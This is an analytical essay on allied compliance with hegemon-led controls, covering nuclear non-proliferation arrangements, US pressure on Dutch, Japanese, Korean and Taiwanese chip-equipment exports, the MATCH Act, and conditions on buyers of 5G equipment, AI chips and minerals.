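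They trace the collusion to the superpowers' experience with allies such as France and China, which became harder to control after acquiring nuclear weapons. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux, is unconvinced. He thinks the Soviet Union worried about Germany all along, and that the United States changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach it, which made sharing nuclear weapons with allies much riskier. His objection is mainly about why the superpowers began to cooperate, not whether their cooperation worked. If it did work, rivalry between them should weaken the controls. A 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that this is happening as the United States, Russia and China expand or modernise their arsenals.

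### A suppliers' club without the buyers

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, began meeting secretly in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may export and under what conditions. Countries that bought the technology had no seat in the group, although the NPT had promised its parties the fullest possible exchange of nuclear technology.

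India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it wanted to keep its options open. An American document published by the National Security Archive described Prime Minister Indira Gandhi as having "China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines". Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty and objected to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosives. Brazil's objection was partly about status, but India's was about security, so a larger role in drafting the treaty would not have resolved it.

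Denying technology to countries outside the treaty gave some of them a reason to make their own. A 1978 American law required buyers to open all their nuclear plants to inspection. Argentina refused and lost its American supplies of enriched uranium. It started building an enrichment plant in secret and announced in 1983 that it had succeeded in enriching uranium. Brazil, which had bought West German technology in 1975 over American objections, also ran a secret enrichment programme. Clayton and colleagues predict this kind of diversification, though both countries had military governments and may have wanted the technology anyway.

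Brazil and Argentina had rejected the NPT for decades as discriminatory, but in 1991 they accepted much the same duties when they ran the inspections themselves. They agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to verify this. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects, under an agreement it signed later that year with ABACC and the two countries. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

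ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run jointly by Argentina and Brazil, is the closest case in nuclear history to compliance that came purely from having a say in the rules, but other causes contributed. Civilian governments had replaced military rule in both countries by 1985, and their presidents had begun visiting each other's enrichment plants before the agency was created. From 1992, supplier states also refused major nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear material, which gave both a commercial reason to accept it. Their acceptance has still had limits. Neither country has signed the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access, and in 2004 Brazil kept inspectors from fully seeing the centrifuges at its enrichment plant.

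In 2008 the Suppliers Group exempted India from its inspection condition at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. The group decides by consensus, so Austria, Ireland and New Zealand could have blocked the exemption. They held out for stricter terms but gave way. India put its civil reactors under inspection and repeated its pledge not to test, but kept its weapons. It gained trade that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get. China later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan and argued that an older contract covered them. The exception the United States had won for India made it harder to refuse China one for Pakistan, as had happened with exceptions in CoCom.

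### Protest by states that comply

Members without nuclear weapons have complained about the bargain from the start. At the first review conference, in 1975, the nuclear powers mainly wanted more members and stronger inspections, while most non-aligned states wanted to examine critically whether everyone had kept their promises, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*.

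In 2017 the dissatisfied states wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members. They negotiated it at the United Nations under rules that allowed a majority vote, so the nuclear powers could not block it. The nuclear-armed states did not take part, and 122 countries voted for the text. It took effect in 2021 and has 75 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. The dissatisfied states had full control over the wording but gained no power over the countries whose conduct they wanted to change. They remain bound by the NPT, and their protest has not led them to seek nuclear weapons.

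The NPT's latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had produced four drafts. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reported that the first draft mentioned Iran's "non-compliance", while the last said only that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, and even that remained in dispute. The last draft also no longer contained passages on North Korea's programme or a direct call for new American–Russian arms talks.

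Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus at the 11th NPT Review Conference to wording on Iran that the United States had insisted on. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) likewise described a deadlock over one regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blamed the nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. Both explanations can be true, because a deal on Iran would have saved the document, but the nuclear powers had already removed most new commitments from it.

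The treaty's obligations continue when a review conference ends without a final document, and the failures to agree on one in 2015 and 2022 did not lead states to withdraw. The treaty may instead weaken gradually. BASIC, a British research group, argues that governments increasingly treat its duties as separable, so that each can demand inspections or disarmament without accepting the other in return.

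### Voice, protection or no choice

Most members probably kept their promise because it required them to do little that they would not have done anyway. They lacked either the industry to build a bomb or an enemy that would have justified one. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, the treaty was shallow for these states, so their compliance shows little about the effect of having a say in the rules or of being coerced.

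American protection was neither sufficient nor necessary for states that could have built nuclear weapons to decide against them. Sweden belonged to no alliance and had studied how to make a bomb since the 1940s. It gave up the idea in the 1960s, after a long domestic debate over the cost and morality of nuclear weapons, and signed the NPT in 1968. Sweden sat on the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty, but the domestic debate had largely turned against the bomb before serious drafting began.

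Taiwan shows that a state can comply with nuclear controls without having a say in them. It lost its place in the United Nations and the IAEA after Beijing took China's seat in 1971, yet it still admits the agency's inspectors under an arrangement that involves the United States. Taiwan's dependence on the United States explains its compliance better than any sense of ownership over the rules.

When allies doubted that the United States would protect them, consultation became part of what they received for not building nuclear weapons. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. That April he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT, and Washington agreed to a Nuclear Consultative Group in which the two governments discuss how the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend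 the South. Like West Germany in the 1960s, South Korea gained a say in its protector's plans, but the rule against having its own bomb did not change.

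## Chip-making equipment and the allies asked to restrict it

On 7 October 2022, the United States largely barred its companies and citizens from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips, before any ally had agreed to match the rules. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA pulled engineers out of Chinese factories within days, while Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling and servicing machines there. The United States then pressed the governments of other supplier countries to follow, and they moved at very different speeds.

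| State | First matching rule of its own | Time after October 2022 | What its firms could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment, July 2023 | 9 months | Sell equipment for older chips |
| Netherlands | Licences for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines, September 2023 | 11 months | Sell older models and service installed machines |
| Taiwan | Licences for exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, June 2025 | 32 months | Run TSMC's plant in China with American permits |
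| South Korea | No equivalent rule by December 2024 | – | Run Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China with American permits |

### The agreements of 2023

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on chip-making equipment in January 2023. None of the three governments published it, so outsiders cannot compare what Washington asked for with what it got. The threat behind the talks was that the United States could extend its own controls to Dutch and Japanese machines that contained American technology. No government announced any compensation for lost sales.

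Neither new rule named China. Japan required individual licences for exports to all but 42 friendly countries and territories, and the Dutch rule applied to every destination outside the European Union. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes many of the two countries' steps as discreet, and as an attempt to satisfy Washington while limiting Chinese retaliation. Euronews (2023) reported that the Dutch were also interested in moving the decision to the EU level. That would have made it harder for Beijing to single them out, but the rule stayed national. Three days after the Dutch government published it, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

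In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands both controlled items that the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves out, so CSIS's further claim that they cannot do this is too strong. EU law lets a member state add items to its own list for reasons of public security.

The Dutch rule took effect in September, but ASML held licences to ship several of the newly controlled machines until the end of the year. Shortly before the licences expired, the government partly revoked one.

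### What China bought in the meantime

Chinese chipmakers used the delay and the gaps in the rules to buy the machines they could still get. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), they bought more than $13 billion worth of deep ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 such machines now run in Chinese plants. Chinese engineers have used this older equipment to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips by exposing each wafer several times, at higher cost and with more defects.

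China's share of ASML's machine sales reached a record 41 per cent in 2024, Tom's Hardware reported. It was 33 per cent in 2025, according to an ASML presentation cited by TrendForce. The company expects China to provide about 20 per cent of total sales in 2026.

Press figures for China's share of ASML's 2025 sales differ mainly because they use different totals. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, gives €24.5 billion in machine sales and €32.7 billion in total sales, which include servicing and upgrades. China's 33 per cent share of machine sales is about €8.1 billion. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, gives China 29.1 per cent of total sales, or about €9.5 billion. The two figures are consistent if servicing and upgrades in China brought in about €1.4 billion. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over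 ASML export controls* (2026) applies the 33 per cent to total sales, which overstates the Chinese business by more than €1 billion. CSIS gives 27 per cent for the year, but that matches China's share of machine sales in the first half only. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the share rose to 42 per cent in the third quarter.

ASML disputes that its customers were stockpiling. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, the company attributed the surge largely to a backlog of orders from before 2022. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the machines it ships are in factories, Parameter reported. But IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have enough machines for three years of expansion. Both accounts could be true, because a company can install machines well before it needs their full output. Either way, a ban on new sales would have less effect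 now than in 2023. Restricting maintenance would now have more effect than restricting sales, since IO+ estimates that output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without maintenance.

### The same rule from a different office

The United States went beyond the Dutch rule less than seven weeks after it took effect. In October 2023, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, Washington began restricting two of ASML's older immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, on the ground that they contained some American parts. Immersion machines are the most precise deep ultraviolet machines. ASML now had to deal with two licensing offices, and members of the Dutch parliament asked what the American restrictions meant for Dutch sovereignty.

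In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models. Its new rules adopted American wording on lithography, according to Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch Government*, and ASML expected no effect on its earnings. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* called the result "same rules, a different regulator". The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision for Dutch security.

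This is about as close as the chip disputes come to changing how a rule is made without changing what it says. If writing the rule themselves matters to officials, the Dutch should have applied it at least as carefully as the Americans did, but the licensing decisions that would show this are confidential. The Dutch gained the power to judge individual sales. They did not turn the licence requirement into a ban, since ASML could still sell a version of the 1980i to China a year later, according to heise online.

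American pressure may not have been the only reason for the decision. Techzine points out that Dick Schoof, who had become prime minister that July, once ran the Dutch intelligence service and was more suspicious of China than his predecessor, Mark Rutte.

The American exemptions of December 2024 rewarded this kind of alignment. They largely spared listed partner countries from the new American rules on exports of chip-making equipment. The list included the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan, so equipment shipped from South Korea or Taiwan to certain Chinese plants could need an American licence. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced further controls, on equipment for measuring and inspecting chips.

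### Permits for Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

South Korea and Taiwan were more exposed because their companies own factories in China. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes older processors in Nanjing. These plants all need American tools. The October 2022 rules would have stopped many deliveries, but Washington gave the three companies one-year permits within days and later made them open-ended. In 2025 it announced it would withdraw those permits at the end of the year, then replaced them with yearly approvals.

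The permits gave the companies a strong reason to follow American rules, whatever their governments did. But each permit lasted only one year, so it was of little use to a company planning a factory over ten years. Washington could also change the terms at each renewal, which is the arbitrary power that Lanoszka calls domination.

The United States also wanted the South Korean government to act. In 2023, when China was considering limits on the American memory maker Micron, American officials asked Seoul to discourage its companies from taking any sales Micron lost, according to press reports. Seoul left the decision to the companies. The following year the United States urged it to adopt equipment controls like those of Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea avoided writing a rule of its own, but the American rules of December 2024 restricted sales to China of one of its most valuable products,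 high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used with AI chips.

TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, stopped making chips for Huawei in September 2020, after the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to cover those chips. Taiwan's government added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers almost five years later. By then the listing probably changed little for TSMC, though it may have mattered to smaller firms that supply materials or build factories.

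### Nexperia

In autumn 2025, a Dutch decision about the chipmaker Nexperia set off retaliation that stopped car factories on another continent. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on a US blacklist since December 2024. On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, which covered Nexperia.

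The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency supply law to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive and put almost all its shares under independent management. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace him to qualify for an exemption. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure and said he had evidence that the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. CSIS judges that American pressure was part of the cause. The timing supports that, but a government worried about losing a supplier could have acted without that pressure.

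China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70 per cent of the company's chips. The parts cost little, but carmakers cannot quickly test and approve substitutes. Honda shut down production in Mexico and estimated that the shortage would cut its yearly operating profit by about ¥150 billion, or nearly $1 billion.

The United States and China settled much of the dispute between themselves. The X account amuse recounts that Donald Trump agreed to suspend the ownership rule for a year. Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths and allowed trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants to resume. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November.

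The Netherlands bore the retaliation, and the United States then traded away the rule that had helped cause the crisis. A government that remembers this will expect to suffer more the next time it acts on an American concern, and will be less confident that Washington will keep the rule in place. The comparison is imperfect because China was punishing the Dutch takeover of a Chinese-owned company, which went further than an export control.

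### What the MATCH Act would require

In April 2026, members of Congress introduced bills that would replace open-ended talks with a deadline. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the House text both require negotiation first, but they differ in how long it may last and how much discretion American officials have afterwards.

| Provision | Senate text | House text |
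|---|---|---|
| Time to reach agreement | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| What triggers controls on an ally's exports | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would materially harm US security | Officials cannot certify that all allies have matched |
| Licence applications for Chinese advanced-chip plants | Refused as a matter of policy | Presumption of denial |
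| Expiry | None | Five years |

Under the Senate text, American officials would draw up the list of controlled equipment within 60 days. The list would have to include every immersion lithography machine, so a Dutch negotiator could not get the 1980i removed. Allies could choose the legal form of their own controls, provided their policies have the "same practical effect". The text calls an agreement reached with "positive incentives" the best path but doesn't specify any incentives. Allies would therefore have some say over the form of the rule but very little over its content.

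Any amount of American content could be enough to bring a foreign machine under American controls. Servicing covers remote advice, software updates and training as well as repairs. The Senate text's countrywide controls would not apply to existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate, including the Korean and Taiwanese factories.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the bill into the annual defence act, Eastland reported. Negotiators had softened one provision so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines, rather than face an outright ban. The April texts already used licences for this, with a policy or presumption of refusal, so the value of the concession depends on how officials treat applications. The defence act had not yet passed, though Congress has passed one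 every year for decades.

The Senate's deadline of 150 days, about five months, is shorter than the time Japan and the Netherlands took in 2023. After the January understanding, Japan brought its rule into force in about six months and the Netherlands in about seven. The extension would lengthen the deadline to about eight months. But the Dutch rule of September 2024 took effect a day after it was announced, so the Dutch government can move fast when the wording exists and the minister agrees.

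American capacity to negotiate could be a tighter limit. According to CSIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the specialists who negotiated earlier arrangements and has cut back staff contacts with foreign governments. Officials could therefore reach the deadline after little negotiation, which would give allies good reason to regard the consultation as a formality.

In the simple condition for compliance, a deadline works by raising *p*, the chance that the hegemon carries out its threat. It can also rule out deals that both sides would prefer. One opponent of the bill, amuse on X, imagines the Dutch prime minister offering to stop servicing the best machines at several advanced Chinese plants at once, in return for case-by-case licences for older factories. A president might want that trade, but the bill would allow it only if it had the same effect as American controls.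 American industry groups, including the chip-equipment association SEMI, made a related objection in October, warning that technical definitions written into law go out of date.

### The sponsors' case and the charge of a double standard

FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, says the bill would make allied suppliers match American restrictions, closing the gap that voluntary alignment left. Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, says American toolmakers are losing Chinese sales to allied rivals. John Moolenaar, a supporter of the bill who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually drive ASML out of the market.

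According to amuse on X, Moolenaar's committee found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. This is strong evidence that the controls left a great deal of trade untouched, but weaker evidence that allies took business from American firms, because the total includes American sales. American firms were more clearly disadvantaged in servicing, since Dutch engineers could work in some plants that American engineers had to leave.

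ASML argues that tighter limits would speed up China's development of its own chip-making machines. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and China has already been working on them for years. CSIS reports that in December 2025 Beijing told chip plants to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. It also estimates that Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1 per cent of the country's needs. Further controls may make the effort more urgent, but such a low share suggests that they would hurt China for years before domestic substitutes arrived.

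European critics also accuse Washington of a double standard for asking ASML to give up Chinese customers while letting Nvidia sell advanced AI chips in China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, IO+ reports. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has called the American limits economically motivated. Such grievances can weaken compliance. CoCom's members also became less willing to restrict sales when they saw the United States seeking exceptions for its own exporters.

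The charge is somewhat weaker than it was in the spring. Eastland reported that by early December Nvidia had stopped selling China the H200, the best chip it could legally ship there, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and nearby markets in the three months to October. The defence package also contains a ban of at least 18 months on sales of the next, more powerful generation. If both measures pass, Congress will have restricted Nvidia as well as ASML.

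### The European response

Dutch ministers objected early and became blunter over time. In written answers in May 2026, the government said that each country is responsible for its own export controls (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the Netherlands shared its partners' security concerns but preferred a "surgical" approach that judged each application on its merits and singled out no country. In June he went to Washington to lobby lawmakers and the commerce secretary, a step he called exceptional (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026).

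Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* reported that by November Sjoerdsma was telling parliament that "we will not simply be told what to do". He added that his government would ask the Trump administration not to enforce the bill if it became law. That request is an attempt to lower *p* after Congress has tried to raise it. On the eve of a summit in early December, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with its own reasons to highlight the quarrel.

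Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has a direct stake because some of ASML's suppliers are German. One of them, Zeiss, warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately. Šefčovič told the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, a guest at the meeting, about the EU's concerns and said afterwards that European controls had no leaks. Greer agreed to keep talking but stressed that the bill came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*.

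Šefčovič and the bill's sponsors may both be right about the facts. Most of the machines China bought were exported legally under Dutch rules, so they were not leaks. The sponsors object to what those rules allow.

Sjoerdsma said that the Netherlands and the EU would also consider countermeasures. One option is the EU's blocking statute of 1996, which forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws it lists and lets them sue for damages. The EU would first have to add the MATCH Act to the list. The statute has a poor record. In 2018 the EU used it to protect trade with Iran from American sanctions, but large companies such as Total and Maersk left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the United States.

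ASML would face a harsher version of the same choice. It makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, and Washington could stop those exports. China provides about a fifth of its sales, while American parts go into nearly all of its most valuable machines. The blocking statute would make it illegal for ASML to obey Washington, but would not protect it from losing the American parts it depends on. European governments gave their companies similar orders in the 1982 pipeline crisis, but none of those companies depended on American technology for its whole business.

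The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since late 2023, targets the coercing government rather than European firms. If a qualified majority of member states agrees that a foreign country is coercing one of them, the EU can respond with tariffs or with limits on services, investment and public contracts. IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* reports that a Dutch party leader had already proposed using the instrument against American limits on ASML. Using it would impose a real economic cost on the United States, but assembling the majority could be difficult. The French minister said he was worried but would wait to see what Congress decided, and Poland's deputy minister wanted the two sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other.

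China is also pressing foreign companies not to comply with American restrictions. Decrees it adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions, IO+ reports. ASML could therefore break Chinese rules by complying with American ones. Beijing has also threatened to retaliate over the MATCH Act, and the Dutch have reason to take that threat seriously after the Nexperia dispute.

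### What the bargaining changed

The 2023 talks did affect the Dutch rule, which covered fewer machines than Washington wanted and did not restrict servicing. The United States ended the concession on machines within weeks by imposing its own rule, but the one on servicing has lasted more than three years, and ending it is now one of the bill's main aims. Consultation thus delayed restrictions on the most valuable sales, and ASML's Chinese customers used the delay to buy machines they could keep under later rules.

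In 2026 the gains have been smaller. The White House reportedly asked congressional staff to confine the bill to equipment for advanced chips, and negotiators softened the part on servicing. American toolmakers and their trade groups were also lobbying, so these changes cannot be credited to the Dutch alone.

The Dutch government repeatedly held out for narrower rules rather than simply obeying Washington, but it gave way whenever Washington could restrict the machines without its help, as with the 1970i and 1980i. In those cases, refusing would not have saved any sales, and adopting the rule at least returned the licensing decisions to The Hague. South Korea could delay because Washington already had leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix through their permits.

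There is less evidence of backlash than the language of late 2026 suggests. The Dutch accepted American wording in 2024, when it cost almost nothing, and resisted in 2026, when a fifth of ASML's sales was at risk. Cost alone could explain that difference. The best evidence of an objection separate from cost is that Dutch members of parliament raised sovereignty over the 1970i and 1980i, although ASML expected no loss, but the government still adopted the rule. The new Dutch effort to organise European countermeasures may also reflect resentment, but a government trying to protect its largest company would do the same without it.

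A clearer test of whether the threat produces compliance or backlash may come soon. Jetten intends to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If the act becomes law by the end of the month with the Senate's timetable, the Netherlands and Japan will have until late May 2027 to match it, or late August with the extension. If they adopt equivalent rules and license as strictly as the United States does, the threat will have worked. If the Dutch government accepts American control over ASML but refuses to help enforce it, even though Dutch licences would impose the same limits at the same cost, that would be much better evidence of backlash than anything its ministers have said.

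## Conditions on buyers of telecom networks, AI chips and minerals

The Netherlands can bargain with Washington because it licenses exports of a machine that no other country makes. Most states have nothing comparable to withhold. They buy phone networks, AI chips and refined minerals from abroad, and the supplier's government can attach conditions to the sale. A buyer that dislikes the conditions can go without or turn to a rival supplier, so its leverage depends largely on how good the rival's offer is.

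### Huawei and the 5G networks

From 2018 the United States urged other governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks. American officials argued that the Chinese government could order the company to spy on or disrupt a foreign network, which Huawei denied. The main alternatives, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, were often more expensive.

| Country | US treaty ally | Relations with China at the time | Decision on Huawei's 5G equipment |
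|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Dispute over interference in Australian politics | Excluded it in August 2018 |
| Britain | Yes | Worsening, especially over Hong Kong | Allowed a limited share in January 2020, banned it that July |
| India | No | Deadly border clash in June 2020 | Left it out of trials in 2021 |
| Germany | Yes | Large trade, no direct military dispute | Agreed in 2024 to remove it from the network core by the end of 2026 |
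| South Korea | Yes | Chinese boycotts over an American missile defence system | No ban; one operator uses it |
| Brazil | No | Large trade | Allowed it in public networks |

Fear of China explains which of these countries excluded Huawei better than an alliance with the United States does, but it doesn't explain every case. India, which has no such alliance, shut Huawei out after losing soldiers on its border with China. South Korea hosts American troops and had suffered Chinese pressure, but did not exclude the company. That pressure may have made it more cautious about provoking Beijing. Vietnam has long-standing territorial disputes with China, yet China Focus' *The Alliance Tax* (2026), a student prize essay, describes it as resisting American pressure for a formal ban because it depends on Chinese parts and finance.

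The cost of replacing equipment also matters. Australia decided before its operators had built their 5G networks. In Germany, the consultancy Strand Consult estimated that Chinese suppliers had provided 59 per cent of the 5G radio equipment by 2022, and the government let much of it stay. The political scientists Alanna Krolikowski and Todd Hall compared Japan, Britain and Germany and found "non-decision decisions", in which governments postponed a choice or worded it so vaguely that neither power could openly take offence.

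Britain is the most useful case for judging pressure. American officials warned for months that letting Huawei in could harm intelligence sharing, but in January 2020 the British government allowed it and capped its share of the outer network at 35 per cent. In May Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain's cyber security agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for equipment built with replacement parts, and in July the government ordered operators to remove Huawei by the end of 2027. The United States had given Britain less reason to buy Huawei's equipment by making it worse, while the threat to Britain had become no more believable. Rebellious Conservative members of parliament and China's crackdown in Hong Kong also pushed the government towards a ban, so the chip rule was probably not the only reason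 for the reversal.

Canada suffered for cooperating with the United States. It arrested Huawei's finance chief at Washington's request in December 2018, and China detained two Canadians for almost three years. China Focus also attributes Chinese tariffs on canola to that arrest, but China imposed those tariffs in 2025 in response to Canadian duties on Chinese electric cars. Canada hedged in trade in January 2026, when the two countries agreed to lower both sets of tariffs, but the deal did not change Canada's 2022 ban on Huawei.

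### Rationing AI chips

Buyers of 5G equipment could buy from European suppliers, but buyers of the best AI chips have had far less choice because Nvidia dominates the market and American rules cover its products wherever they are made.

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explained that the rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners had almost unrestricted access. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargoes had none. All other countries faced a national cap on computing power, which the law firm compared to Allied rationing in the First World War.

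The rule capped each middle country at about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. A company that passed an American security review could get more than six times the national cap, so the rule rewarded trusted companies more than cooperative governments. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the stated aim was to deny advanced AI to malicious actors while supplying those who accepted safeguards.

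Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group, including Poland, which hosts American troops and spends a larger share of its income on defence than most NATO members. The European Commission objected that the EU was no security risk and should be able to buy without limits. The split was also awkward because goods move freely within the EU's single market.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. Allies had objected, but so had Nvidia and other technology companies, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. The new president was also undoing much of his predecessor's work. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the influence of middle-group governments, and because the rule was not enforced, it provides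 no evidence about whether they would have complied.

### Deals in the Gulf

Bilateral deals replaced the rule. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in June 2025 that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran the data centre and its cloud service, the Bangkok Post reported. This condition is demanding because the buyer pays for a data centre that someone else operates.

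In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with Washington on a huge computing campus in Abu Dhabi, which American cloud companies would help the Emirati firm G42 to run. The Emirates offered money and cheap energy, and promised to follow American security standards. The Commerce Department took until November to authorise G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each.

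G42 had already begun removing Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. These steps are better evidence of compliance than a signature, because they were costly and hard to reverse. Self-interest is enough to explain them, since G42 wanted American chips and capital and could not get both without giving up its Chinese partners. Poland and the Emirates had been in the same group under the diffusion rule. The Emirates got a tailor-made deal within months because they had something to offer.

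### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that supply or buy the materials, chips and energy used for AI. *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* (IBTimes UK, 2026) lists eight original partners, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and the Emirates. Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, listed the European Union and Qatar as members by June. According to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, 24 countries had signed the group's declaration by the second half of 2026, including only two South-East Asian states, the Philippines and Singapore. Taiwan endorsed the declaration without signing it.

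Members decide very little. The founding declaration does not appear to bind them as a treaty would. On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second text (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). In it, they call the protection of sensitive technology "a shared endeavor" and promise working groups, with five proposed on subjects such as supply chains and security. The text gives no member a vote on American export controls or a right to advance notice of them.

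Singapore was one of the ten. The next day the United States put it on a list of five countries that need licences for advanced AI chips. The working groups may still give members some influence, but this evidence suggests that members are informed more than they are consulted.

### Malaysia's promise to align

A trade agreement can turn alignment with the dominant power's rules into a legal duty. Malaysia signed one with the United States on 26 October 2025. In return for a 19 per cent tariff, and none on 1,711 products, it agreed to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US", according to a clause quoted in Charles Hector (2025), a critic's blog. Another article, in the text published by the American Presidency Project, requires Malaysia to "endeavor to align" its border measures with relevant ones that Washington may adopt in future. Malaysia would have no part in writing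 either set of rules.

The two governments described this differently. USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* mentioned only "cooperating on export controls". Malaysia's trade ministry presented the pact as protecting the country from unilateral American tariffs while leaving its sovereignty intact, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025). Critics called it a surrender. The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed 'act of surrender' amid sovereignty concerns* reported that in response the minister, Zafrul Aziz, told parliament that a related article on matching American trade restrictions required Malaysia to discuss them and act only if necessary.

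The agreement needed ratification, and in January 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he wanted written assurances first, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices* (2026). On 20 February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs from which the pact offered relief. Three weeks later the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the pact "null and void", Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026) reported. Its status then became less clear. Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026). In June the government was trying to strike out a lawsuit that five opposition members of parliament had brought over the pact (The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026)). In July Johari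 was promising to consult parliament before any decision to ratify (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)).

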